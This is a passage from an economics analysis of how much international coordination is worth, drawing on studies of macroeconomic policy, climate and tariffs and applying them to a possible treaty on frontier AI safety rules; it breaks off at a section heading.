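Governments choose which treaties to join, and this can make a useless treaty look effective. Suppose ten countries have frontier developers. In five of them, developers would test 80% of their models thoroughly without any treaty, and in the other five they would test 20%. The first five sign a treaty that requires testing. Someone who compares members with non-members will find a difference of 60 percentage points, even though the treaty changed nothing.

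Looking at changes over time removes that difference, since the members were ahead before they signed. Some bias remains because governments often sign when they are already planning to become stricter. If the five members would have gone from 80% to 90% anyway while the others stayed at 20%, the estimated effect of the treaty would be 10 points too high.

The bias can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If such governments were already about to become more repressive, the treaty would appear to have done harm. This may explain part of the strange result for the children's convention, so the review's findings that treaties failed need as much caution as its findings that they succeeded.

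Studies in the review found larger effects when they measured from the date a treaty was signed than when they measured from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If so, talks on AI could be valuable even without a binding result. But selection could also explain the pattern, because governments that had already decided to change their behavior would sign at about the time they changed it.

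The British bank study largely avoids the problem because the banks didn't choose their minimums, and the regulator apparently set them for reasons unrelated to lending. A study of treaties would need a similar situation, such as countries that joined for reasons unrelated to how they would have behaved without the treaty. That is hard to find even among nearly 200 countries, and a study of frontier AI rules would have almost nothing to compare because only two countries are at the frontier.

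Reports of good compliance from inspectors of a future AI treaty wouldn't show whether the treaty had changed what states did. In Roussel and colleagues' harmony world, two states would comply perfectly with a treaty that added nothing, while in their trust world two states would comply just as well with one that had prevented a race. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what each government had planned to do if the talks failed, which governments seldom reveal while negotiating.

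## What studies of macroeconomic policy coordination found

Researchers can rarely compare what countries agreed to in a treaty with what they would have done separately. Since the 1980s, economists have calculated the difference for monetary policy (a central bank's control of interest rates and the money supply) and fiscal policy (a government's spending and taxes). They have used models because actual agreements are rare, but most of the early models were fitted to data on trade, prices and output.

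### Why separate policies can leave everyone worse off

When the US Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, Americans spend more, partly on imports, which raises output abroad. But the dollar also falls, so American goods become cheaper and take sales from foreign companies. The net effect on other countries can be good or bad. High interest rates strengthen a country's currency, which makes its imports cheaper and lowers its inflation, but they also weaken its trading partners' currencies and raise inflation there.

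Oudiz and Sachs (1984), in *Macroeconomic Policy Coordination among the Industrial Economies*, credit Koichi Hamada with the pioneering studies of policy coordination (1974, 1976). In his approach, each government has targets, such as full employment and low inflation, and a few instruments for reaching them. In the Nash outcome, each government chooses the best policy for itself given the others' policies. Some other set of policies would usually bring every country closer to its targets.

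Suppose output in two identical countries is 4% below target. Each unit of monetary expansion raises a country's own output by 1%. Each government's loss is half the square of its output gap, so the loss starts at 8. Expansion also draws in imports, which worsens the country's trade balance and improves the other country's. Through this effect, each unit adds 1 to the expanding country's loss and subtracts 1 from the other country's.

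A government acting alone stops expanding when the benefit of closing more of the gap no longer exceeds the damage to its trade balance. This happens after three units, when output is 1% below target and the loss is 0.5. If the two governments expand together, their trade balances don't change, so both can expand by four units and reduce the loss to zero. Separate policies therefore remove 7.5 of the original loss of 8, and coordination removes the remaining 0.5.

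A spillover alone isn't enough to create such a gain. Suppose governments care only about output and inflation, and a foreign expansion raises both in the same proportion as a domestic one. Each government can then undo whatever its neighbour does by adjusting its own interest rate, so they have nothing to bargain over. In the example, they do, because a foreign expansion improves the trade balance and a domestic one worsens it. Oudiz and Sachs point out that the gain also disappears if a government has enough instruments to reach all its targets without help.

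They therefore found most of the arguments they read for coordination unconvincing. One widely publicised analysis had shown that West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States could together bring about a recovery without inflation. But it had not shown what each could do alone, so it could not show what they would gain from coordination.

### How Oudiz and Sachs calculated the gain

Governments have seldom coordinated their macroeconomic policies. The main example that Oudiz and Sachs cite is the Bonn summit of 1978, where the leaders of the large economies agreed to expand their economies together. After the recession of 1980 to 1982, several politicians and economists called for another joint expansion, but the American government refused. Oudiz and Sachs used large econometric models to estimate how much the United States, West Germany and Japan were losing by acting separately,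 which, as far as they knew, nobody had tried before.

The study used two models, the Federal Reserve Board's Multicountry Model (MCM) and the model of Japan's Economic Planning Agency (EPA). Each contains multipliers, which give the effect of a change in one country's interest rates or government spending on output, inflation and the trade position in the United States, Japan and West Germany. The study started from a forecast for 1984 to 1986 in which output averaged 5.5% below potential in the United States, 6.0% below in Japan and 10.7% below in West Germany.

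Next they needed a welfare function for each government, to weigh output against inflation and the current account (roughly, the trade balance plus income from abroad). They didn't ask officials what they wanted. Instead, they assumed that the forecast was already the Nash outcome, so that no government could do better by changing its own policy. If a small rise in government spending changes output by ΔQ, inflation by Δπ and the current account by ΔCA, this assumption means that

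ΔQ + u₂Δπ + u₃ΔCA = 0,

where u₂ and u₃ are the weights on inflation and the current account, and the weight on output is 1. A small change in interest rates gives a second equation of the same form. The multipliers supply all the changes, so the two equations determine the two weights.

The weights on inflation came out very high because both models implied that governments could raise output with little inflation, and governments weren't doing it. By the MCM's estimate, the American government considered an extra percentage point of inflation as bad as losing 4.5% of gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP). Oudiz and Sachs acknowledged that officials might have believed the trade-off was worse than the models showed.

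This step strongly affects the result. It attributes unemployment entirely to what governments wanted, not to mistakes or political deadlock. A government that dislikes inflation so strongly also benefits little from any extra output that coordination makes possible.

Finally, they calculated a cooperative outcome. Many agreements would leave all three countries better off, so they picked the one that maximises the product of the countries' gains, a standard solution to bargaining problems. They assumed that each country would keep the agreement.

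### Gains of a fraction of a percent

The table shows the gain for each country as the equivalent of a percentage increase in GNP, sustained for three years.

| Calculation | United States | West Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| EPA model | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| MCM, if the United States also wants a smaller trade deficit | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| MCM, if the rest of Europe acts with West Germany | 0.54 | 0.56 (Europe) | 2.96 |

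In the first row, the American gain adds up to about half a percent of one year's GNP over the three years. The policy changes behind it are much larger. The United States cuts its central bank's lending rate by 2.1 percentage points, and West Germany and Japan cut theirs by 5.8 and 5.5 points, the largest cuts Oudiz and Sachs allowed, since rates had to stay positive. American output rises by about 1% on average, but inflation also rises by about 0.15 points. With the weights inferred from the forecast, the extra inflation cancels most of the benefit.

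Japan gains most because American policy affects it strongly. A rise in American government spending of 1% of GNP is worth 0.78% of GNP to Japan in the EPA model and 0.43% in the MCM. Japanese and German policies have little effect on American welfare in either model, so the United States has little reason to bargain. West Germany's gain is 11 times as large in one model as in the other.

The estimated gains were small largely because trade links were weak. In 1982, American exports of goods to the European Community were worth only 1.6% of American GNP. If Americans had imported 1% more from West Germany, German GNP would have risen by 0.02% directly, and indirect effects might have tripled or quadrupled that.

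For the last row, Oudiz and Sachs tripled the effects of German policy on the other two countries, to represent a Europe that follows Germany's lead. The American and Japanese gains roughly tripled too. Trade within Europe was also much heavier than trade across the Atlantic. French exports to West Germany were worth 2.4% of French GNP, against 0.9% for exports to the United States. Oudiz and Sachs expected coordination among European countries to be worth several times as much as coordination among the big three, and suspected that this was why Europe had built institutions for it.

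The third row tests the view of many economists that American policy was simply wrong, with too much spending and interest rates that were too high. Oudiz and Sachs assumed that the American government cared about its trade deficit, and in the new Nash outcome it cut spending by 2% of GNP and lowered its lending rate by 4.6 points without any agreement. Interest rates were then already low, so coordination could achieve less. West Germany was worse off after the American change than before, even when all three countries then coordinated.

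Results from the MCM did not support another common argument, that governments had made the recession of the early 1980s worse by competing for strong currencies. According to this argument, each government raised interest rates after oil prices rose in 1979, to strengthen its currency and make imports cheaper. The currencies could not all rise against each other, so the effort failed and left every country with interest rates that were too high. The argument is logical, but when Oudiz and Sachs added a 50% rise in oil prices, the gain from coordination was slightly smaller than before for the United States and Japan, and about the same for West Germany.

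They concluded that governments' dislike of inflation, rather than a lack of coordination, prevented a general expansion. Their estimate leaves out some possible benefits, such as deals that exchange economic policy for concessions on trade or security, and better information about other countries' plans. It also treats the multipliers as fixed and known. But later studies also found small gains, including three from 1985 and 1986 listed in Frankel's *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination* (1988).

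### Better domestic policy leaves less to coordinate

In *Global Implications of Self-Oriented National Monetary Rules*, Obstfeld and Rogoff (2002) argued that coordination had not necessarily become more valuable, even though trade and finance linked countries much more closely than in 1982. They calculated welfare from the satisfaction of the households in the model, rather than inferring a welfare function from what governments did.

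In Obstfeld and Rogoff's model, wages are set in advance, so they can't adjust when productivity or demand changes, and people work too much or too little. A central bank can correct this with a good monetary rule. Households can also share risks with people abroad through financial markets. Obstfeld and Rogoff found that, under plausible conditions, the rules central banks choose separately become more like the ones they would choose together as domestic rules improve and financial markets offer more insurance. An agreement between central banks then adds little, because each bank has already corrected its own country's problem and markets have spread the risks.

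They called the lack of coordination a "second-order problem" compared with the benefits of stabilising each economy, unless people are extremely averse to risk. The phrase has a mathematical basis, because near the best policy the loss from a mistake grows with the square of the mistake. Halving the mistake therefore removes three quarters of the loss. In the earlier example of two countries without rivalry, separate rules are half as strict as the joint rule and forfeit a quarter of the achievable welfare. If they were only 10% too weak, they would forfeit 1%.

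The result therefore depends on countries' separately chosen policies already being close to the joint optimum. Obstfeld and Rogoff's model contains few of the distortions that might push those policies further from it, and other economists have looked for conditions in which separate policies fall far short of it.

### Imbalances can make the gain much larger

Bodenstein, Corsetti and Guerrieri (2025), in *The Elusive Gains from Nationally Oriented Monetary Policy*, argue that the gain from cooperation changes with the state of the world economy, so no single number describes it. Their model has two countries that each produce a traded good. If productivity or saving diverges between them, one borrows from the other. When the countries can trade only ordinary bonds, which pay the same whatever happens, the gain grows with the size of their foreign debts and assets.

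The incentive to act selfishly resembles the incentive to impose tariffs. A country that produces a distinctive good has some power over its price, and can gain by making its exports more expensive relative to its imports. Monetary policy can do this by reducing production. Large international debts plausibly strengthen the incentive, because a change in interest rates or export prices then shifts more wealth between debtor and creditor.

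In Bodenstein and colleagues' model, the gain from coordination can reach several times the cost of economic fluctuations. Sergeyev (2022), in *Discussion of "The Elusive Gains from Nationally Oriented Monetary Policy"*, summarised an earlier version of the paper as finding that uncoordinated policy could be much worse than coordinated policy, and noted its many robustness checks.

However, the cost of fluctuations is small in the simplest models. If people value consumption on a logarithmic scale and it varies by about 2% around its trend, removing all the variation is worth half of 0.02², or 0.02% of consumption. Five times that would be 0.1%. The cost is higher in models such as Bodenstein and colleagues', where people get used to a standard of living and dislike falling below it. Even so, a gain of "multiples of the cost of fluctuations" might be no bigger than the gains Oudiz and Sachs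 found.

A worldwide shortage of traded goods, as in the 1970s, may also raise the gain from coordination. A central bank that lets the price of those goods rise encourages its country to produce more of them. Its own citizens bear all the harm from the inflation, while part of the extra supply goes to other countries. Central banks acting separately will therefore let these prices rise too little.

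These results are compatible with Obstfeld and Rogoff's, since coordination may add almost nothing in ordinary years and much more when countries have diverged or share an unusual shock. An average over many years would hide the difference.

### When cooperation weakens a government's promises

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff showed that governments can end up worse off if they cooperate than if they don't. Every estimate so far has ruled out this possibility. According to Frankel's summary of the result, coordination can reduce welfare if it makes it harder for a government to commit credibly to low inflation.

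The problem arises because workers and companies set wages and prices in advance, based on the inflation they expect. A government is then tempted to create more inflation than they expected, which lowers the real cost of labour and raises employment for a while. Workers know this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

A country acting alone has some protection against this temptation. If it stimulates its economy on its own, its currency falls and imports become more expensive, so inflation rises faster than it would otherwise. If two countries stimulate their economies together, neither currency falls against the other, so the stimulus causes less inflation and is more tempting.

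A small model shows the effect. Let m be a country's money growth, mᵉ the growth that workers expected, and m* the other country's growth. Inflation is m + θ(m − m*), where θ measures how much a falling currency adds to it. The government's welfare is λ(m − mᵉ), its benefit from surprising the workers, minus half the square of inflation. A government acting alone chooses

m = λ/(1 + θ),

because each extra unit of money raises inflation by 1 + θ. Two governments acting together choose m = λ, because the exchange rate no longer matters to them.

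With λ = 4 and θ = 1/3 (invented values), inflation is 3% if the two governments set policy separately and 4% if they meet each month to agree on the best joint policy. Workers expect these rates, so employment is the same in both cases. Cooperation therefore makes both countries worse off, raising the inflation loss in each from 4.5 to 8.

This is consistent with the rule that the best joint policy is never worse than separate ones. The best joint policy here is zero inflation, which would remove the loss completely, but it works only if the governments can commit to it before workers set their wages. An agreement that lets the governments change course together lacks that commitment, and it removes a restraint that each had imposed on the other.

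Oudiz and Sachs, in *International Policy Coordination in Dynamic Macroeconomic Models*, found that coordination may also reduce welfare if governments give too little weight to the future. If fear of depreciation keeps two such governments from creating a boom they would later regret, coordination removes that fear and lets them go ahead.

### When governments believe different models

Coordination can also go wrong because governments misunderstand the economy. In 1986, the Brookings Institution asked the teams behind twelve leading econometric models to simulate the same changes in policy. Their results differed, especially for the effects on other countries. After a 4% increase in the American money supply, output in the other industrial countries rose in five of the models and fell or stayed the same in seven. The estimates ranged from a fall of 0.7% to a rise of 0.4%.

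Frankel and Rockett (1988), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree on the True Model*, used these simulations to test what would happen if governments coordinated anyway. They used one model to represent the American government's beliefs, one for the beliefs of the other members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and one for the way the world really works. Each could be any of ten models, which makes 1,000 combinations.

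For each combination, they first calculated the Nash outcome, with each side relying on its own model. Then they calculated the agreement the two sides would reach, with each side again judging the benefits by its own model. Such an agreement almost always exists, although neither side may understand why the other accepted it. Finally, they used the third model to calculate the agreement's actual effects.

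For example, suppose the Americans believe the Federal Reserve's Multi-Country Model and the others believe the OECD's model. Each side thinks policy is too tight but fears that expanding alone would worsen its trade position, so they agree to expand together. If either model is right, the side that believed in it gains. If any of three other models is right, both sides lose.

The table gives the number of combinations in which monetary coordination helped or harmed, as Frankel reports them.

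| What governments know | US gains | US loses | No effect | Others gain | Others lose | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusts its own model and knows the other's | 546 | 321 | 133 | 539 | 327 | 134 |
| Each trusts its own model and must guess the other's before they cooperate | 600 | 398 | 2 | 643 | 355 | 2 |
| Both use an average of the ten models | 200 | 800 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 |

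In the first row, coordination harms the United States in almost a third of cases. These odds make coordination look slightly too favourable, because in 100 of the 1,000 combinations the American government happens to believe the true model and can't lose. In the other 900, coordination helps it about half the time. Coordination does worse when the bargain also covers fiscal policy, producing gains in 494 cases for the United States and 477 for the other countries.

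Averaging the models didn't solve the problem. The last row contains only ten cases, one for each model that might be true, and the United States gains in two of them. The policy derived from the compromise model includes a 4.4% cut in the American money supply, which would harm American output in most of the individual models.

The results also depend on which models are included. In an earlier version with eight models and 512 combinations, *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model* (Frankel and Rockett, 1986) found that monetary coordination helped the United States in 289 cases and harmed it in 206. When fiscal policy was included, coordination helped in 183 cases and harmed in 228. In a related experiment on a central bank and a finance ministry within one country, Frankel found that bargaining raised welfare in 819 of 1,210 combinations.

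These counts give every model the same weight, although some are surely better than others and one is a small approximation of another, so they are not probabilities. They also ignore the size of gains and losses. A reader who trusts one model more than the rest can look at just the combinations in which that model is true.

In the simple example of two countries with output gaps, coordination does harm if each country's benefit from the other's expansion is less than half of what it expected. Each country loses a net 0.5 by expanding one unit further than it would alone, and expects to gain 1 from the other's extra expansion. If it really gains only 0.5, the agreement achieves nothing. If the effect is the same size but has the opposite sign, each country loses 1.5, three times the net gain it expected. Negotiators therefore need a roughly accurate estimate of the spillover, and this is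 where the Brookings models differed most.

### Knowing more may be worth more than agreeing

Governments may not even know how fast their economies are growing. Frankel cites a study of American GNP figures in which the difference between early and final estimates of real growth had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, when growth averaged only 2.4% a year. If the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%. A government that mistakes a boom for a slump may ask its partners for the opposite of the policy it needs.

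Frankel compared the gain from coordination with the gain from correcting such mistakes. Even if both sides know the true model, coordinating monetary policy is worth only about 0.1% of GNP to the United States when that model is the OECD's, and nothing measurable when it is the MCM. The largest figure in the four models he reports is about 0.7%. He gets these percentages by taking the square root of the change in a quadratic welfare function, which makes small gains look larger. For a country whose output is 5% below target, the 0.1% gain is equivalent to closing less than a hundredth of a percentage point of the gap.

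By contrast, a government can gain a lot without any agreement if it discovers it has been using the wrong model. In one case, the United States believes a different model when the OECD's is true, and correcting the mistake is worth 1.9% of GNP. Coordination between governments that already know the true model would be worth about 0.01% of GNP in the same case. When governments can change both monetary and fiscal policy, learning the true model is almost always worth more than coordinating.

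This gives governments a different reason to talk, since they can tell each other which models they use, pool their evidence or pay for joint research. In Frankel's calculations, the United States did better in 563 cases, and the other governments in 511, when governments agreed on an averaged model and then coordinated than when each trusted a single model and acted alone. Almost all of the improvement came from averaging the models, which governments could have done without coordinating their policies.

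### The case for coordinating under uncertainty

Atish Ghosh and Paul Masson objected to the pessimism about uncertainty. They argued that a government that knows it might be wrong can weigh each model by the chance that it is true, and sign only agreements that raise its expected welfare. Some of these agreements will turn out badly, but on average they will help. Frankel replied that this holds only if governments choose the right weights, and he saw no reason to think that they do. Different governments would all have to arrive at the same correct set of beliefs, which professional economists had not done. A government that chose the wrong weights might be content with its decision while, in his words, "actually ruining the economy".

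Ghosh and Ghosh (1991), in *Does model uncertainty really preclude international policy coordination?*, argued from 11 global models that uncertainty can give governments an additional incentive to coordinate. Suppose, for example, that an American expansion is equally likely to raise or lower European output by 1%. The average effect is zero, so a calculation based on averages would find no spillover. But if European output is already at its target, Europe loses either way. An American government acting alone would ignore that loss, so its policy would be less cautious than one the two governments chose together.

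The two sides partly agree. Ghosh and Masson (1991), in *Model Uncertainty, Learning, and the Gains from Coordination*, also found that policymakers who believe the wrong model and never learn can do great damage with active policies, whether or not they coordinate. It may then be best to fix money supply growth in advance and let exchange rates float freely. But if governments update their beliefs as they observe the economy, coordinated policy does better than either uncoordinated active policy or money growth fixed in advance.

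The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly governments learn. In Ghosh and Masson's model, governments learn by observing how the economy responds to policy. Frankel and Rockett had doubted that governments learn fast enough for this to matter. Governments had watched the same economies for decades and still disagreed, either because they learned slowly or because the economies kept changing before anyone understood them.

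## How far the macroeconomic estimates transfer to AI

If coordinating frontier AI rules resembled coordinating monetary policy, a treaty might be worth a fraction of a percent of output, which would hardly justify years of negotiation. Whether the two are similar depends mostly on why the macroeconomic gains were so small. The economist Anton Korinek has linked the two fields only in passing, so most of the comparison is inference.

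### Weak and strong spillovers

In the earlier example of two identical countries, a unit of strictness was worth h to each country. Suppose instead that a unit is worth h to the country that adopts it and θh to the other, where θ is the strength of the spillover, and that there is no rivalry. A country acting alone still chooses s = h/c, but two countries choosing together choose s = (1 + θ)h/c.

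When both choose the same s, world welfare is 2(1 + θ)hs − cs², which equals (1 + 2θ)h²/c under separate rules and (1 + θ)²h²/c under the joint rule. The gain from coordination is the difference, θ²h²/c, or θ²/(1 + 2θ) as a share of welfare under separate rules. The table gives welfare in units of h²/c.

| Spillover θ | World, separate rules | World, joint rule | Gain from coordination | Gain as a share of welfare under separate rules |
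|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 33% |

The gain depends on the square of θ because a weak spillover both leaves separate rules only slightly too lax and limits the harm that each missing unit of strictness does abroad.

This probably explains much of the macroeconomic result. The large economies of the 1980s traded little with each other relative to their output, so θ was low. The square relationship comes from the example, though, and real economies needn't follow it. When Oudiz and Sachs tripled the effects of German policy on the United States and Japan, those two countries' gains roughly tripled instead of rising ninefold.

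A loss of control over AI belongs near the bottom of the table. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with labour markets, points out that powerful systems endanger everyone, whoever builds them. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, similarly described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the declaration in arguing that states already have a legal duty to address the threat.

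Rivalry can produce a large gain even when the spillover is weak. If each unit of strictness also transfers r to the other country, the gain becomes (θh + r)²/c. With θ = 0.1 and r = 0.4h, the gain is 0.25 in the table's units, which is 25 times as large as without rivalry. Someone who thinks the gain for AI is small therefore has to show that both the spillover and the rivalry are weak.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the rivalry, arguing that a country can regulate and still compete because the only advantage that matters is being able to deploy AI while managing its risks. It cites the history of nuclear power and biotechnology in support. If this is right, r is much smaller than governments think, and persuading them of that would achieve part of what a treaty would.

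A fully shared danger doesn't guarantee a large gain from coordination either, because countries may be careful without a treaty, as in Roussel and colleagues' harmony world. If strictness above some level removes no further risk, then with θ = 1 and no rivalry, the gain is largest when the rules countries set separately are at two thirds of that level, and falls to zero when they reach it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause alone when risk is high because it can rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster.

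### Korinek's conditions

Many spillovers need no treaty at all. Korinek (2017), in *Currency wars or efficient spillovers?*, proved that countries acting separately reach an efficient outcome, one where no agreement could help any country without hurting another, if three conditions hold:

- Each government takes world prices as given.
- Each government has the policy instruments it needs to control its country's transactions with the rest of the world.
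- International markets are complete and work well.

The result holds even if every country has serious economic problems at home. Under these conditions, one country's policy affects others only through prices. If an American testing rule makes American models more expensive, foreign customers lose and foreign developers gain, but this only transfers wealth. A treaty could reverse the transfer, but it couldn't make everyone better off.

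The first condition can hold for a small country, which can't move world prices, or for a large one that chooses to ignore its influence, as the Federal Reserve says it does with exchange rates. The countries leading in frontier AI fit neither description. A few companies in two countries build the leading models, and the American government restricts chip sales to China partly to protect its lead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that network effects, data and scarce talent give whoever is first a large advantage. In the two-country example, a government that took world prices as given would mostly disregard r, which no government at the frontier seems willing to do.

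Korinek thinks cooperation should aim to stop governments from using market power, as the World Trade Organization does with tariffs. But it is hard to tell when they are using it. He showed that one can always find domestic goals that would justify the same policy. Washington can call a chip restriction a safety measure and Beijing can call it an attempt to hold China back, and no one can tell from the restriction alone which is right.

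AI also does badly on the second condition. Governments can track shipments of advanced chips reasonably well, but they have little control over a model that anyone can download. Italian programmers got around the ban on ChatGPT within days. Korinek proposes that countries with better instruments help those with worse ones. The Basel III international bank standards do this through reciprocity, under which a regulator applies another country's requirement to its own banks when they lend in that country. Reciprocity might have stopped much of the lending that moved to foreign branches in Britain. For AI, a developer's home government could bar it from offering a model in any country whose safety test the model had failed.

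Poor instruments can also lead to wasteful competition, in which governments pay for measures that cancel each other out. If two countries subsidise data centres to get ahead of each other and both fail, they would gain by coordinating to spend less, even if this did not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The third condition fails completely for catastrophe risk, because a developer pays nothing for endangering foreigners. In discussing this condition, Korinek lists "the development of a general AI that endangers humanity" among global externalities (harms to others that have no price), beside greenhouse gases, antibiotic resistance and nuclear proliferation. In his worked example, which is pollution, each country counts only the harm to its own people, so larger countries restrain themselves more. A worldwide tax equal to the total harm would correct the externality.

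The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much is lost when countries set AI rules separately. Suppose a country would suffer a share *a* of the harm that its developers might cause, and that the burden of a rule grows with the square of its strictness, as before. The country would make its rule *a* times as strict as the best rule for the world, and by acting alone it would forgo (1 − *a*)² of the achievable improvement. Two countries that share all the harm equally would forgo 25%. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output but only 4% of its people, so it would forgo about 56% if harm is counted in money and 92% if it is counted in lives.

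If two countries that each bear a quarter of the harm made an agreement considering only their own interests, it would recover just over half of the gains lost when they act separately. Four fifths of the benefit would go to countries that hadn't signed, which is an argument for letting those countries contribute, for example by paying for inspections.

Korinek expected the gains from coordination to be small where markets are close to perfect, and possibly much larger where countries use market power heavily or markets fail badly, as in financial crises. Frontier AI has both heavy use of market power and severe market failures, but Korinek did not estimate any gains.

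### The same calculation for climate and tariffs

Economists have calculated gains from coordination for a danger that everyone shares and for pure commercial rivalry. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) studies a shared danger, climate change, using a model of the economy and the climate with ten regions that represent about 200 countries. To keep free-riding realistic, it treats a region of 38 medium-sized countries as 38 governments, each of which counts only 1/38 of the region's benefit from cutting emissions.

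The study compared a world without climate policy, the Nash outcome, and full cooperation. Net benefits are measured relative to no policy, in 1990 dollars discounted to 1990.

| Result | Separate policies (Nash outcome) | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Average carbon tax in 2000, per ton of carbon | $0.24 | $6.19 |
| Net benefit, world | $42.5 billion | $343.8 billion |
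| Net benefit, United States | $2.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net benefit, China | $8.7 billion | $39.4 billion |

The gain from coordination is about $301 billion, or 88% of the total improvement over no policy. By the formula above, 16 equal countries that shared the harm would forgo the same proportion by acting separately. The proportion for AI should be lower if two governments control nearly all dangerous development and would suffer much of the harm themselves.

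The climate gain is small relative to income. World output in 1990 was about $22 trillion, so $301 billion was a little over 1% of one year's output, which is within the range that Oudiz and Sachs found for macroeconomic policy. When a danger is shared, most of the improvement comes from cooperation, but the improvement can still be small. In Nordhaus and Yang's model, warming does moderate damage, mostly decades later, and they discount it heavily. The gain for AI could be far larger if a catastrophe is likely, soon and close to total, but the macroeconomic studies provide no evidence on whether it is.

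The United States does worse under the joint policy than under separate ones, because it would have to make expensive emissions cuts early while most of the benefit goes to developing countries later. Nordhaus and Yang concluded that it might refuse to cooperate without side payments. The leader in AI may be in a similar position. The joint policy also requires patience, because every region except Japan would consume less in total up to 2050 than with no policy. An AI treaty might bring benefits sooner, but voters would notice the delay in new products long before anyone could show that a catastrophe had been avoided.

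Tariffs involve no shared danger. A country that raises them makes foreign suppliers accept lower prices and shifts profits to its own firms, so it gains at others' expense until they retaliate. This corresponds to the two-country example with θ = 0 and positive r. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data* (Ossa, 2014) models seven regions and 33 industries using 2007 trade data. In the version where governments also favour politically influential industries, a government that raises tariffs alone gains 1.9% on average and each of the others loses 0.7%. If all the governments raise tariffs, the tariffs average 63% and the governments lose 2.9% on average compared with actual tariffs.

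In the version of Ossa's model without lobbying, moving from a worldwide tariff war to negotiated tariffs would raise real income by 3.4% everywhere. That is several times most of Oudiz and Sachs's estimates, so rivalry alone can make coordination valuable. Ossa regards the figure as an upper bound because it compares the worst case with the best. He calculated that past negotiations had already secured about 85% of the gain, and that further talks could raise real income by only another 0.5%. An estimate that started from the tariffs of 2007 would therefore have missed most of the value of trade cooperation. Frontier AI has no agreement like the one on tariffs, so most of whatever gain exists is probably still available.

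Even with good data, these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Ossa's 3.4% falls to 1.7% if buyers switch between suppliers more readily. In Nordhaus and Yang's model, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1%, which gives the future more weight, quadruples the carbon tax under cooperation. They noted that the discount rate and the damage from warming, which also matters a great deal, both involve human preferences and can't be settled by natural science alone. An estimate for AI would be similarly sensitive to its assumptions, in addition to having problems specific to AI.

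### What AI data can't settle

The method of comparing separate policies with joint ones suits AI rules as well as it suits tariffs or emissions, but the inputs are harder to obtain. Oudiz and Sachs had models estimated from decades of statistics, and Ossa had trade flows by industry. Ossa's simulation of a trade war without lobbying gave a median tariff of 58%, which he could compare with the average of about 50% usually reported for the trade war that followed America's tariff increases of 1930. Economists have no such episode against which to check a simulation of AI.

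Oudiz and Sachs's method of inferring what governments want from what they do wouldn't work well for AI, because the same rules can be consistent with very different gains from coordination. Suppose that c = 1, θ = 1 and both countries have chosen a strictness of 0.5. If they think a unit of strictness is worth only 0.5 and feel no rivalry, the gain from a joint rule is 0.25. If they think it is worth 1 but fear losing 0.5 to the rival, the gain is 2.25, nine times as large. Asking officials might not help much, because a government that wants concessions has a reason to exaggerate its fear of falling behind.

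Irreversibility is another reason for caution. A central bank that gets interest rates wrong can change them at its next meeting, so models of monetary policy can reasonably treat mistakes as small deviations from the best policy. Obstfeld and Rogoff's finding that coordination is a second-order problem depends on that assumption. But a country whose AI safety rule was slightly too weak might lose everything, because it could not correct the rule after a permanent loss of control. Forgone progress is easier to recover, although deaths during a delay are permanent.

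### Agreements based on wrong beliefs

The danger of governments coordinating on the wrong model, which Frankel and Rockett studied, should be worse for AI. Their ten models described economies that statisticians had measured for decades, whereas people who study AI disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is a few percent or 75%, and about whether a risk ceiling in one country makes the world safer.

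In the two-country example with θ = 1 and no rivalry, coordination lowers world welfare if strictness is worth less than three quarters of what governments believe. Suppose both governments believe a unit of strictness is worth h to each country when it is really worth kh. Acting separately, they choose h/c, and world welfare is (4k − 1)h²/c. Acting together, they choose 2h/c, and world welfare is (8k − 4)h²/c. The gain from coordination is therefore (4k − 3)h²/c. This equals h²/c if their belief is correct (k = 1), zero if k = 3/4, and −h²/c if k = 1/2. If they have underestimated the danger by half (k = 2), the gain is 5h²/c, although an even stricter rule would then be better.

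Because the gain is linear in k, uncertainty alone doesn't reduce its expected value. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average gain is still 1. The harm comes from systematically exaggerating the danger by more than a third. This supports Ghosh and Masson's position that governments can coordinate sensibly under uncertainty, and also Frankel's reply that their beliefs must be roughly right on average. Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about which beliefs are right on average, and the macroeconomic literature offers no way to tell which side is biased.

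Frankel's other conclusion, that knowledge can be worth more than coordination, applies better to AI. In the same case, with k equally likely to be 0 or 2, average world welfare is 3 under separate rules and 4 under a joint rule. If the governments learned the true value of k, the average would be 6 if they still acted separately and 8 if they coordinated. Learning alone therefore adds 3, compared with 1 for coordination alone, and it doubles the gain from coordination. These odds are invented. Governments can't wait for the catastrophe to learn the truth, but they could pool evidence from evaluations and lesser incidents, which the dialogue between the United States and China might achieve without any joint rule.

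Harmful agreements are in one respect less likely for AI than for macroeconomic policy. The governments in Frankel and Rockett's study could nearly always find a deal, because each expected to benefit from a change in the other's policy. A government that thinks AI isn't dangerous expects no benefit from another country's safety rule, unless it wants to slow its rival down. Disagreement about the danger is therefore more likely to prevent an agreement than to produce a harmful one, at least until an incident frightens both sides into a hurried deal.

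### The people outside the agreement

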